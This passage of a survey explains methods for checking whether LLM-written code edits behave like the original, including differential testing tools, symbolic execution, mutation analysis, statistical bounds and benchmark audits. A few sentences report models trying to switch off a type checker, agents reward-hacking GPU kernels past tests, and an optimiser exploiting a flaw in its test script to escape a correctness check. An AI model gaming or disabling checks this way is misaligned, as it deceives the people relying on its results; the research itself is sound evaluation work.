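ProbeGen, the tool by Allamanis and Yin, has the LLM propose test inputs over several rounds. In each round, the LLM writes a short Python program that yields one or more inputs, and ProbeGen checks these against the functions' type annotations before running the functions on them. If all the results match, ProbeGen shows the LLM the inputs tried so far and their outputs, and the LLM proposes new inputs. The search stops at the first difference or when the budget runs out.

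An evaluator can use such a budget to ask for several independent proposals at once or to allow more rounds of feedback. To compare the two, Allamanis and Yin ran a search on each of 600 LLM-written programs, branching five ways in each of five rounds, which can take up to 3,905 LLM calls per program. In 449 of these searches, at least one proposal exposed a difference. Allamanis and Yin then calculated how often smaller searches would have succeeded on those 449.

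Extra rounds helped more than extra proposals, although a few independent proposals kept the LLM from getting stuck on one idea. The most cost-effective approach was to start with several proposals and branch less in later rounds, which reached a 90% success rate at about a quarter of the cost of branching equally in every round. The main experiment used three proposals in the first round, two follow-ups to each in the second, and one follow-up to each in the third and fourth, for at most 3 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 21 calls. The 90% applies only to differences that the large search could find, so the success rate on all differences is probably lower.

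When two candidate programs have agreed on every test so far, *BACE* includes the tests that both pass in the prompt for a new input generator. The LLM can then target cases that those tests leave out.

LLM-written inputs should supplement the existing tests, not replace them. Of the programs that Allamanis and Yin could check with both ProbeGen and the benchmark's unit tests, 5.9% failed the unit tests even though ProbeGen had found no difference. The existing tests also take far less compute, so it makes sense to call the LLM only for edits that pass them. The LLM's code should also run in a sandbox, because in one case the model tried and failed to switch off the type checker before generating its inputs.

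### Tests aimed at a patch in a repository

In a large project, the edited function may be private or need arguments that take pages of code to set up. The tester then has to find code that a test can call and that calls the edited function, directly or indirectly.

PatchDiff, by Wang and colleagues, finds the route by watching the existing tests. It compares an LLM's patch with the developers' own fix and works as follows:

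1. PatchDiff runs all of the project's tests under both patches and records a call trace each time a test reaches a function that either patch modified. The trace lists the functions called on the way, from the test down to the modified function.
2. The first function in a trace that does not belong to the test code becomes a target function. PatchDiff keeps at most ten targets and prefers those with the fewest calls between them and the modified function.
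3. For each target, an LLM receives both patches, the code of the functions in the traces and the shortest trace under each patch. It has to reason about how the patches affect the target and then write a test file that passes under one patch and fails under the other. It gives ten answers per target.
4. If a file doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail under both, the LLM repairs those tests until they pass with the developers' fix. It gets two rounds for this.
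5. PatchDiff discards tests that enter the project through a function other than a target, and tests whose results are unstable.

PatchDiff needs a repair step because its tests must be complete, with expected answers. The LLM often has to correct its guess at the output of the developers' code, which a probe would avoid. However, complete tests give the evaluator ordinary test files that the project can keep.

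Wang and colleagues also tried two general-purpose test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 of the patches. PatchDiff found 56 patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix, and the other two tools found none. Setup problems explain much of the gap, since they left Pynguin with tests for only 3 patches and CoverUp with tests for 40. Unlike PatchDiff, the two generators also aim to run as much of a file as possible, whether or not the patch affects it.

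PatchDiff cannot find a route to the changed code if no existing test reaches it. DiffTestGen (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026), a tool for Python pull requests, finds routes by analysing the source code. It works backwards from a changed private function through its callers until it reaches functions that users can call, and gives the LLM up to five of the shortest paths. For a change to `_run_validator` in the data-conversion library marshmallow, for example, a path shows that the test can call the public method `validate`.

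DiffTestGen then measures which changed lines the tests have run, in both the old and new versions, and shows the LLM the lines they missed. It stops when the tests have run every changed line or when a round brings no progress. Measuring the old version matters because an edit may delete code. If the original had a special case for empty lists and the edit drops it, tests could run every line of the new version without ever using an empty list. The old version's coverage would show that the deleted lines had not run, prompting the LLM to try an empty list.

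### Inputs found by symbolic execution

Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of concrete values. At each branch that could go either way, the tool follows both directions and records the condition for each. Each path through the program then has a list of conditions, and a solver searches for values that satisfy them all. Any solution is a concrete input that makes the program follow that path.

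In *Practical, low-effort equivalence verification of real code*, Ramos and Engler use this method to compare two C functions. Their tool, UC-KLEE, runs the first function on unknown arguments, restores the memory, and runs the second on the same arguments, keeping the conditions from the first run. At the end of each combined path, the solver checks whether the results can differ. If they can, it produces an input that shows the difference.

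Both the scan and the binary search can be run on a sorted array [a₀, a₁, a₂] to find x. The scan first tests whether a₀ = x and returns 0 if it does. The binary search starts at index 1 and returns 1 if a₁ = x. An input follows both of these paths when a₀ = x, a₁ = x and a₀ ≤ a₁ ≤ a₂, and the solver can satisfy these conditions with [0, 0, 0] and x = 0. This input is a counterexample because the two functions return different indices, and the solver finds it without relying on random inputs.

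Following every branch in this way gives eight combined paths for arrays of length three:

| Result of the scan | Further conditions | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a₁ = x | 1 |
| 0 | a₁ > x | 0 |
| 1 | none | 1 |
| 2 | none | 2 |
| −1 | a₁ < x and a₂ < x | −1 |
| −1 | a₁ < x and a₂ > x | −1 |
| −1 | a₁ > x and a₀ < x | −1 |
| −1 | a₁ > x and a₀ > x | −1 |

These eight paths account for all 6 × 10³⁷ inputs of this length, and the functions disagree on exactly one path.

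UC-KLEE also builds inputs that contain pointers. *Under-Constrained Symbolic Execution* (Ramos and Engler, 2015) illustrates this with a function that adds up a linked list. The list begins as an unknown pointer. On one path the pointer is null and the function returns 0. On another the function follows the pointer, so UC-KLEE creates a list element with unknown contents, including an unknown pointer to the next element. This repeats up to a depth the user sets, producing lists of length zero, one, two and so on without anyone writing them by hand.

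The original experiments compared functions from two widely used C libraries, Newlib and uClibc, with ten minutes for each function. Of 143 functions, 57 differed, and at least 7 of the differences were real bugs. For instance, Newlib's `remove` failed on directories, although the POSIX standard requires it to delete them as well as files. A fuzzer would find this bug only if one of its random file names happened to match a directory. Many of the other differences arose where the standard was vague.

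The main weakness of symbolic execution is the number of paths, which can double with every branch. Twenty independent if-statements can produce about a million paths, and a loop may add more without limit. UC-KLEE reduces this number by starting at the function of interest instead of at the beginning of the program. When checking patches, it also drops paths that have not run any changed code and cannot reach any.

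UC-KLEE starts in the middle of a program, so it doesn't take into account what the callers guarantee. Nothing in the code of the array search requires a sorted array, so UC-KLEE would soon report a difference on an unsorted one. The user can prevent this with a few lines of C that skip such inputs. In floating-point arithmetic, the tool replaces an unknown with a single example value, and it never tries two pointers to overlapping memory. It therefore works well for integer and string functions but poorly for numerical kernels. CrossHair, which Dristi and Dwyer list among the existing tools, looks for differences between Python functions in a similar way.

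### Measuring an input set with planted faults

If both programs agree on every test input, the evaluator still needs to know whether those inputs could have exposed a fault. Coverage, the usual measure, can show that the inputs are inadequate, since inputs that never run a changed line cannot reveal a fault in it. High coverage is much weaker evidence that they are adequate. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which reviews earlier research on test quality, reports that coverage does not correlate strongly with fault detection among test suites of the same size.

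Mutation analysis measures that ability more directly. The evaluator makes copies of the reference program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the inputs on the reference and every mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants whose output differs from the reference's on at least one input. An input detects a mutant only if it makes the faulty code run and produce a wrong value that changes the output, whereas coverage records only whether the code ran.

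Here are four mutants of the scan and three sets of inputs. Set A uses the array [2, 4, 6] with x = 2 and x = 5. Set B adds x = 6 for the same array, and set C adds the array [5, 5, 9] with x = 5.

| Fault planted in the scan | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at index 1 | detected | detected | detected |
| Stops one element early | missed | detected | detected |
| Tests `a[i] >= x` instead of `a[i] == x` | detected | detected | detected |
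| Returns the last match | missed | missed | detected |
| Mutation score | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The two inputs in set A already run every line and take every branch of both the scan and the binary search, so sets B and C can't improve coverage. The mutation score can measure their advantage over set A. Only set C reveals that the LLM's edit changed the code's behavior.

However, the result depends on the choice of mutants. Tools such as MutPy for Python and Major for Java make mutants automatically by changing an operator or a constant or deleting a statement. The first three mutants in the table are of this kind, and set B would score 100% on them but miss the faulty edit. A person or an LLM has to come up with the fourth by considering what mistakes a faster search might plausibly contain.

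Automatic mutants also tend to be easy to detect. Dristi and Dwyer made 2,652 mutants with MutPy for their similarity benchmark, and the average mutant gave the same output as the original on only 9.3% of inputs. In their tests, DIFUZZI detected every non-equivalent single-edit mutant, but only 92% of the non-equivalent programs that a person or an LLM had written separately. A low mutation score is therefore good evidence that the inputs are weak, but a high score is only slight evidence that they are adequate.

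Some mutants behave exactly like the original. If the loop condition of the scan changes from `i < n` to `i != n`, no valid input can reveal the change, because `i` starts at 0 and rises by one until it reaches `n`. The evaluator should leave such mutants out of the score. But deciding whether a surviving mutant is equivalent is the same problem as checking the LLM's edit, so in practice a person judges the survivors.

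Each surviving mutant that is not equivalent to the original reveals a missing test input. SWE-ABS, by Yu and colleagues, uses surviving mutants to strengthen SWE-bench's tests in two stages.

The first stage of SWE-ABS uses coverage to guide test writing. An LLM writes new tests from the bug report, the developers' fix and the existing tests, then loosens any that depend on incidental details such as the wording of an error message. Next, SWE-ABS uses program slicing to find the lines that can affect the changed code or be affected by it, looking only within the same function or class to keep the analysis manageable. The LLM then writes more tests for any of those lines that have not run.

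The second stage uses mutation: an LLM writes variants of the developers' fix that are meant to be incorrect but still pass the original tests. Three LLMs vote on whether each variant is relevant to the bug and whether it is actually equivalent to the fix. For each incorrect variant that passes the first-stage tests, an LLM writes a test that rejects it. If a test rejects an equivalent variant, the LLM relaxes that test.

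A change to the web framework Django shows why the second stage is needed. The new code had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The developers' version converts the password with `str()`, but 25 LLM patches left the conversion out. The original test used the password "secret", so the faulty line ran without an error. A number as the password makes the same line fail.

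Yu and colleagues measured each part's contribution by counting the tasks in which the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed before. The LLM's initial tests did so in 190 of 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised the count to 198, and adding the mutation stage raised it to 251. The tests for unexecuted lines probably added little because the initial tests already ran most of the relevant code.

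Tests produced this way still need human review. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which a new test required a detail of the developers' fix that a different correct fix could lack. They corrected or removed those requirements before counting. An evaluator checking a refactoring can avoid most of this work by keeping only the inputs from such tests and comparing the new code's outputs with the old code's.

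## What agreement on a finite set of inputs establishes

When edited code matches the original on all N inputs of a differential test, how much this proves depends on where the inputs came from. The easiest case to analyse is N independent random draws from a stated distribution, such as a random sample of the calls a service logged last month.

### From matches to a disagreement rate

Let ε be the disagreement rate, the probability that an input drawn from this distribution is a counterexample. One draw gives a match with probability 1 − ε, and because the draws are independent, all N match with probability (1 − ε)^N. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, calculate this probability for ε = 10⁻⁴ and N = 1,000. The result is 0.905, so a program that is wrong on one input in 10,000 passes a thousand random tests about nine times in ten.

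The evaluator knows the number of test inputs, N, but not the disagreement rate, ε. The standard approach is to rule out values of ε for which the probability of seeing no mismatch in N inputs would be below 5%. Solving (1 − ε)^N = 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate, ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/N). For large N this is close to 3/N, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

| Matching inputs (N) | 95% upper bound on ε | A test set of about this size |
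|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Average MBPP problem |
| 8 | 31% | Average HumanEval problem |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | Eq@DFuzz, complete program |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | Eq@DFuzz, single function |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | |

The first two rows are only illustrations, because people wrote the MBPP and HumanEval tests by hand and the formula doesn't apply to inputs chosen that way. A programmer might test an empty list because empty lists often cause trouble. That test may be as useful as hundreds of random ones, or useless if the fault is somewhere the programmer didn't think of. The Eq@DFuzz rows hold to the extent that the fuzzer's inputs are independent draws.

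The 95% means that an edit with a disagreement rate at the bound would pass at most 5% of the time. The share of passing edits that are wrong can be higher or lower than 5%, because it also depends on how many edits were wrong before testing. Suppose an LLM writes 1,000 edits, of which 100 disagree with the original on 0.15% of inputs and the rest are equivalent. With 2,000 inputs each, about 5 of the 100 pass, so about 5 of the 905 accepted edits are wrong. If 900 of the 1,000 had disagreed at that rate, about 45 of the 145 accepted edits would be wrong, or 31%.

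Making the bound on ε ten times tighter takes ten times as many inputs. Bounding ε at 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 inputs, which takes about 0.03 seconds if each run lasts a microsecond, but more than eight hours if each run lasts a second.

In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) use the same formula and think that hundreds of random tests are enough in practice because most real defects, such as off-by-one errors, affect a sizable share of inputs. That is plausible for first drafts, and 300 matches do bound ε at 1%. However, an LLM wrote the test inputs in their experiments, so the formula does not apply to those tests.

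### The bound holds for one distribution

The binary search disagrees with the scan on 3 of the 8 tiny inputs in the previous section, but on only about 7 in 10 billion of the ten-element random arrays, even when x is one of the elements. Each rate is correct for its own set of inputs, so a bound from the random arrays does not apply to a caller whose arrays contain many repeated values.

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes an AI-written GPU kernel with the same problem. The original code computes 64 numbers, adds them up, and applies GELU, a function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. The AI-written kernel has a wrong loop limit and adds only 32 of the numbers. On the benchmark's default random inputs, both sums are so negative that the two outputs are almost equal. The error exceeds the benchmark's tolerance of 0.01 only when the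 half-sum is above about −2.7. In a simulation of 400,000 output positions, the half-sum never exceeded −3.7, and the largest error was 0.0005. More samples from the same distribution would be unlikely to expose the fault, but sufficiently positive inputs can expose it at any output position.

The natural choice is therefore the distribution of inputs the code will receive in use. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls testing with inputs drawn this way operational testing and contrasts it with debug testing, in which the tester looks for bugs. Debug testing may find more bugs, but only operational testing gives a defensible estimate of how reliable the program is. An evaluator can do both, as long as only the random draws count toward N, so after 500 hand-picked edge cases and 2,000 random calls, N is 2,000.

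The draws also have to be independent. If an evaluator takes 2,000 consecutive calls from a log and they come from 20 customers who each repeat one query, N is closer to 20 and the bound is 14%. Picking calls at random from the whole month avoids this.

Even a valid bound can allow a lot of damage. At 10 million calls a day, a rate of 0.15% would mean 15,000 changed answers daily. The rate also doesn't measure how much each changed answer matters. Frankl and colleagues count a bug's importance only by how often it causes failures, but they note that consequences vary greatly and that one could analyse each level of severity separately. For a payment function, this could mean testing a separate sample of large transfers, because if one call in 1,000 is a large transfer, a sample of 2,000 calls from ordinary traffic would contain only about two.

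### Edits that depend on the tests

The derivation assumes that the edit was final before anyone drew the inputs. If the LLM has seen the inputs, it could in principle write a function that looks up the N expected answers in a table and returns −1 for everything else. This function would match the original on every test and have a disagreement rate close to 1.

Less extreme versions occur in practice. Biberstein and colleagues note that AI agents optimising GPU kernels frequently "reward-hack", producing fast but incorrect code that passes differential testing. Amrollahi and colleagues describe a related risk in training. All correct programs pass a test suite, but some incorrect ones can too, so a model trained to maximise its pass rate may learn to write either. They argue this from the structure of the problem and do not measure it.

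Selecting among candidate edits by test results invalidates the bound, even if the LLM never sees a test. Suppose the LLM writes 20 candidates, each wrong on 1% of inputs, and the evaluator keeps any that matches the original on 300 random inputs. Each candidate passes with probability 4.9%. If the candidates fail on unrelated inputs, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates corrects for this. Solving (1 − ε)^N = 0.05/20 then gives a bound of about 6/N instead of 3/N. Selection also weakens Ravuri and Amarasinghe's point about sizable defects, because the faults that survive a test filter tend to be the rare ones.

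No such simple correction exists when the LLM reads each mismatch and revises its code, or when its developers trained it on the tests. The remedy is to draw a fresh set of inputs once the edit is final. If the edit fails on them and the LLM repairs it, the repaired version needs another fresh set. Each round gives a bad edit another chance to pass, so an evaluator who allows five rounds should limit the chance of error to 1% in each. Bounding ε at 1% then takes about 460 inputs per round instead of 300.

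### Estimating the risk left after fuzzing

Fuzzing researchers have long asked what to conclude when a fuzzer runs for a week and finds nothing. *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (Hamlet, 1985) proposed a theory of how many test points guarantee correctness with a given probability. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites a later argument by Hamlet and Taylor that no such run, however long, supports any confidence that the program has no vulnerability. Their argument is correct about whether a fault exists, since the fault could be arbitrarily rare. *STADS* instead proposes estimating how likely the next input is to do something new, using methods that ecologists developed to estimate how many species they have missed.

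Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, define the residual risk as the probability that the next input reveals a bug. It cannot be larger than the discovery probability, the probability that the next input shows anything new, whether a bug or a part of the code that no earlier input reached. The discovery probability is usually estimated with the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of code parts reached exactly once by the number of inputs.

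This estimate can be badly wrong because one input can reach many new parts of the code together. In an example from Lee and Böhme, 99 inputs leave 4 parts reached exactly once, which gives an estimate of 4%. The 100th input enters a long, rarely used section and raises the count to 1,021. The estimate jumps to 1,021%, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached something no other input reached. Three of the 100 inputs did, so the estimate is 3%.

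On eight real programs, the estimator's median error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. But on four programs in which fuzzing finds crashes, it overestimated the residual risk of bugs by a factor of roughly 40 to 350, because most newly reached code contains no bug.

Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but the 3/N bound is usually tighter when the inputs are independent. After Lee and Böhme fuzzed the font library FreeType for 24 hours, 59 inputs had each reached something no other input had, so their estimate was 59/N, about twenty times 3/N. The discovery probability is more useful for deciding whether further fuzzing is likely to reach new code.

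The 3/N bound does not apply to greybox fuzzing, the coverage-guided kind that DIFUZZI uses. The chance of finding a given error rises during the run, so early inputs are not representative of later ones. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators made for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in greybox fuzzing, so an engineer who relies on them may stop orders of magnitude too early. Estimators designed for greybox fuzzing are not reliable yet either. In 24-hour tests by Lee and Böhme, one gave estimates that were too low by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, while their own gave estimates that were too high by a factor of about 30.

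Coverage-based estimates are also weak for differential testing because a fuzzer can run every line of two functions without revealing a difference between them. Two inputs are enough to cover the scan and the binary search, so the fuzzer stops finding new code almost immediately. A simple solution is to search for differences with the guided fuzzer first, then draw a separate random sample and apply the 3/N bound only to that sample.

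When outputs are numbers, an evaluator may want to know how far the edited program's output could differ from the original's on untested inputs. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez, Frias and colleagues, 2025) fits a curve to the largest differences found so far and extends it to future inputs. The paper tests this method on differences in the number of instructions that Java programs execute, not in their output. For one password check, it uses 3,226 inputs to predict the largest difference among the next 1,000. The predicted upper limit was 50.3 instructions, and the true value was 84. For the next 20,000 inputs, the upper limit was 98.9 and the true value was 96. These predictions are too erratic to justify a tolerance for an edited numerical program.

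### Testing every valid input

Enough random tests can make the bound on ε arbitrarily small, but never zero. To conclude that two programs are equivalent, the evaluator has to run both on every valid input or know something about the programs that makes a smaller set sufficient.

A function of two 8-bit arguments has 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can test them all in well under a second. One 32-bit argument has about 4.3 billion possible values, which take 72 minutes at a million runs a second. Two 32-bit arguments have 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take about 584 years even at a billion runs a second.

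Exhaustive testing proves that two functions behave the same only if each function's behaviour depends solely on its arguments, every run finishes, and the comparison rule covers everything that matters to callers. The evaluator should also test the build that will be used, because a C program that relies on undefined behaviour can behave differently under different compiler settings.

Sometimes a fact about the code greatly reduces the number of inputs that need testing. The scan and the binary search only compare the array's elements with x, so for an array of a given length, the result depends only on how many elements are smaller than x, equal to it or larger. Arrays of 1s, 2s and 3s with x = 2 cover every case. If x occurs at most once, there are 2n + 1 such arrays of length n, of which n + 1 lack x and n contain it. For all lengths from 0 to 100, that makes 10,201 arrays.

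Running both functions on these 10,201 arrays proves that they agree on every sorted array of up to 100 integers in which x occurs at most once. The argument would fail for an interpolation search, which uses the sizes of the elements to guess where x is.

### Sorting networks and the 0–1 principle

A similar shortcut exists for sorting networks, which sort by comparing and swapping pairs of elements in a fixed order. *Zig-zag Sort* (2014) states the 0–1 principle as a theorem: a deterministic, data-oblivious, comparison-based algorithm sorts every array if and only if it sorts every array of 0s and 1s. "Data-oblivious" means that earlier comparisons don't affect which positions the algorithm compares next.

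To see why, suppose the network leaves a larger value b ahead of a smaller value a. If we replace every input element that is at least b with 1 and every other element with 0, each compare-and-swap step puts the 0s and 1s where it put the values they replaced, so a 1 ends up ahead of a 0. Therefore, if the network fails to sort any array, it also fails to sort some array of 0s and 1s.

There are 65,536 arrays of 16 zeros and ones, compared with about 2 × 10¹³ orderings of 16 distinct values. If an LLM shortens a 16-element sorting network and both versions sort all 65,536 arrays, then both sort every integer array, and their outputs match because an array of integers has only one sorted order. The two versions may still put records that share a sort key in different orders.

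The assumption about fixed comparisons is essential. Quicksort violates it by choosing its next comparison based on earlier results. A function that counts the 0s, writes that many at the start of the array and fills the rest with 1s would pass every 0–1 test but corrupt any other array. For networks that choose their comparisons at random, *A Randomised Approach to Distributed Sorting* (2025) gives a weaker version of the principle, in which the failure probability on general lists can be up to n times that on lists of 0s and 1s.

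### Polynomials

Two different programs can agree on all but one of their inputs, but two different polynomials of low degree can't. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma concerns a polynomial of total degree d that is not identically zero. If each variable is drawn independently and uniformly from a finite set S, the polynomial is zero with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of values in S. When two programs compute different polynomials, applying the lemma to the difference between them bounds the probability that the programs agree on an input drawn this way.

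Suppose the original computes a² − b² and an LLM mistakenly simplifies this to (a − b)². The difference, 2b(a − b), has degree 2 and is zero only if b = 0 or a = b. If a and b are random integers from 0 to 999,999, the two versions match with probability at most 2 in a million. One random input is therefore almost certain to expose the mistake, whereas a single match on a general program would only bound ε at 95%.

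In *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, Lipton (2009) recalls that he and Richard DeMillo published a slightly weaker bound in 1978 for use in program testing. Without randomness, testing a polynomial of degree d in n variables can need as many as (d + 1)^n points, or about 3.5 billion for degree 2 and 20 variables. The bound is still used to check formulas, as in *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026), which applies it to limit the chance of accepting a wrong formula for the effect of an intervention.

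The lemma requires both programs to compute polynomials on all inputs, with a known limit on the degree. It also requires arithmetic in a field, such as exact fractions or integers modulo a prime. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic does not qualify. If an edit mistakenly adds 2³¹ · x to an unsigned 32-bit result, the extra term wraps round to zero for every even x, so the programs agree on half of all inputs. The lemma would have limited agreement to one input in 4 billion.

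*Mirage* (2024), a system that searches for faster versions of tensor programs, extends the idea to some of the calculations in neural networks. It runs both versions on random integers modulo two primes, which avoids rounding errors. The method applies to programs built from division, operations that are linear in each input, such as matrix multiplication, and at most one exponentiation on any path from input to output. For this class, repeated tests can make the probability of accepting a version that isn't equivalent arbitrarily small, and doubling the number of tests cuts it from one in a thousand to one in a million. *Mirage* also notes that random tests provide hardly any guarantee for general programs. The faulty kernel from Biberstein and colleagues is outside the class because it takes minimums. Even for programs in this class, a match modulo two primes doesn't show how much the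 two versions differ in floating-point arithmetic.

### Programs with a known number of states

Some programs, such as protocol handlers and device controllers, react to one event at a time and store only which of a few states they are in. If the evaluator knows the maximum number of states the edited program can have, Tsun Chow's W-method, published in 1978, produces a finite set of event sequences on which matching outputs prove the original and edited programs equivalent.

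Take a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. When it is locked, a push is blocked and a coin unlocks it. When it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again, while a further coin comes back out. The W-method needs two ingredients. The first is a set of event sequences that together reach every state and try every event there. The second is a set of events that tell the states apart, and here a single push is enough, because only an unlocked turnstile turns. Adding a push to the end of each sequence, and dropping any sequence that merely begins a longer one, leaves three tests:

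- push, push
- coin, push, push
- coin, coin, push

If the edited turnstile has at most two states and gives the right responses in all three tests, it is equivalent to the original.

Now suppose the edited code has a hidden third state, which it enters after a second coin. It returns that coin but still lets two people through. This version passes all three tests. The sequence coin, coin, push, push would expose the error, because the last push should be blocked. To allow for one extra state, the W-method inserts every possible event before the final push, which gives six tests, including this one. Each further state multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of different events.

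Both machines must be deterministic, respond to every event in every state, and return to a known starting state before each test. The original must also have no two states that behave identically. The limit on states is the hardest condition to justify, because running the program cannot establish it. An evaluator can work out the limit by reading the edited code and counting the possible combinations of values it stores between events. Two true-or-false variables allow at most four states, but a 32-bit counter allows more than 4 billion.

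## How often matching outputs hide a difference

Most edits are checked only with tests that people wrote for the code, and the 3/N bound does not apply to such tests. To measure how often these tests pass an edit that behaves differently from the original, researchers re-examine edits that passed, using more inputs, stricter tests or human reviewers.

False acceptances can be measured by the miss rate, which is the share of non-equivalent edits that pass the tests, or by the hidden-error rate, which is the share of passing edits that are non-equivalent. A reviewer judging an edit that has passed needs the hidden-error rate, which can be far below the miss rate if most of the tested edits are equivalent.

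### Refactorings that passed the supplied tests

For refactoring, both rates come from the Eq@DFuzz experiment by Dristi and Dwyer. They asked six LLMs (CodeLlama, Codestral, StarChat2, Qwen-2.5-Coder, Olmo-3 and GPT-4o) to speed up or simplify the reference solutions to 364 Python tasks. The prompt said to return the code unchanged if no safe improvement existed. Even so, fuzzing showed that between 18.6% (GPT-4o) and 35.1% (Codestral) of the results were not equivalent to the originals. The models broke code about as often when simplifying it as when speeding it up.

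Dristi and Dwyer then ran each task's own tests on the 933 non-equivalent refactorings, and 202 passed.

| Collection | Tests per problem | Non-equivalent | Of these, passed the tests | Miss rate | Hidden-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 333 of 1,507 | 69 | 20.72% | 5.6% |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 194 of 766 | 42 | 21.65% | 6.8% |
| APPS | 21.2 | 406 of 1,265 | 91 | 22.41% | 9.6% |
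| All three | | 933 of 3,538 | 202 | 21.65% | 7.2% |

APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, yet its miss rate is slightly higher. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many APPS tests execute the same paths. APPS also consists of complete programs, which have more places where tests can miss a fault, so comparing the two miss rates doesn't isolate the effect of adding tests.

The hidden-error rates assume that the tests reject no equivalent refactoring. If so, 2,605 equivalent refactorings and 202 non-equivalent ones pass, which is 2,807 of 3,538 (79.3%). The true share of equivalent refactorings is 73.6%, so the tests overstate it by 5.7 percentage points.

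Including the 830 refactorings that Dristi and Dwyer removed because of time-outs or compilation errors could change this estimate. If all of them were non-equivalent and also failed the tests, the apparent rate would be 64.3% and the true rate 59.6%, but the hidden-error rate would stay at 7.2%.

Fuzzing also misses differences, so 202 is probably too low. DIFUZZI, the later tool, caught only 92% of separately written non-equivalent programs. If Eq@DFuzz caught the same share, it missed about 81 refactorings. Code that matches the original on a thousand or more fuzzed inputs will usually also pass a handful of hand-written tests, so the hidden-error rate would be about 10%.

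### Newly written programs

Allamanis and Yin found a higher hidden-error rate in programs that LLMs wrote from scratch. They collected about 10,000 solutions to LBPP, a set of Python tasks that come with unit tests and a trusted solution. In 24.3% of the programs that passed the unit tests, ProbeGen found a difference from the trusted solution that its LLM filter classified as significant. Correcting for the filter's precision of 77.1% lowers the estimate to 18.7% (0.243 × 0.771).

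This figure may be too high for ordinary use because Allamanis and Yin wanted a variety of mistakes. Their prompts cast the LLM as, for example, a "careless" data analyst or a "tired" web developer. On the other hand, the correction does not add back the differences that the filter wrongly discarded or that ProbeGen never found. (About 15% of the programs it found no fault with failed the unit tests.)

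The comparison rule has an even larger effect. With the filter switched off, 43.1% of the passing programs differed from the trusted solution. Many of the extra differences involved invalid inputs or list order, but a refactoring would have to preserve some of the behaviour that the filter excluded.

Adding tests to an existing collection also exposes hidden errors. EvalPlus, a 2023 project, used an LLM and automatic input mutation to give HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), running the same programs on the larger test set lowered the pass rates of 26 models by up to 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model had per task, and changed the models' ranking.

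### Bug fixes in real projects

The best-studied tests are in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had screened for fairness. Wang and colleagues examined 877 patches that had passed these tests, all produced by three tools. When they ran all of each project's test files, they found 68 faulty patches (7.8%). Using PatchDiff, they then found 260 patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix, 215 of which had passed their project's full set of test files.

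Not all of these differences are errors. Of the 77 patches that Wang and colleagues inspected, 22 were incorrect, 4 were correct and 51 were uncertain. Half of the incorrect patches had passed every developer-written test.

The hidden-error rate depends mostly on how many of the uncertain patches are wrong. Assuming the 77 are typical of the 260, about 97 of the 877 patches (11%) are wrong if all the uncertain ones are correct, and about 270 (31%) if none are. Both totals include 23 patches that failed the wider tests but that PatchDiff had not flagged. More reviewers might not resolve the uncertainty. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an older experiment in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches and all five agreed on only 118.

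Yu and colleagues tested stronger agents, the top 30 on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. Their strengthened tests, SWE-ABS, rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed before. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place. Scores fell by an average of 14.56 points, and all 30 agents changed rank.

Yu and colleagues call the rejected patches incorrect, although 53 tasks had new tests that were too strict until the team repaired them. Without those tasks, there are still 1,683 rejections, or 15.2% of the passing patches, so the result does not depend on the repairs.

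The rate of hidden errors found depends on how thorough the second check is. UTBoost, an earlier set of extra tests for the same benchmark, rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches (about 1%). A low rate may therefore mean only that the second check was weak. Harder tasks do not come with better tests either. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent solved 45.89% of the benchmark, SWE-ABS lowered scores by an average of 16.46 points.

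Sometimes the error is in the program that reads the test results rather than in the tests. Wu and colleagues note that UTBoost's developers also corrected the code that interprets the test logs. This correction alone changed the verdict on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified.

Tests that an LLM writes for its own patch are even weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which 50 of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed generated tests (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. For GPT-4o, it was 58 of 176 (33.0%). After the models revised their patches in response to the generated tests, more patches passed those tests, but the share of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose to 25.5% for Claude and 35.9% for GPT-4o. An LLM that optimises code against a checker may even exploit the checker. *Equality Saturation Guided by Large Language Models*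 (Peng, Ji and Xiong, 2025) cites an LLM-based optimiser that found a memory flaw in its test script and sometimes used it to escape the correctness check.

### What carries over to current models

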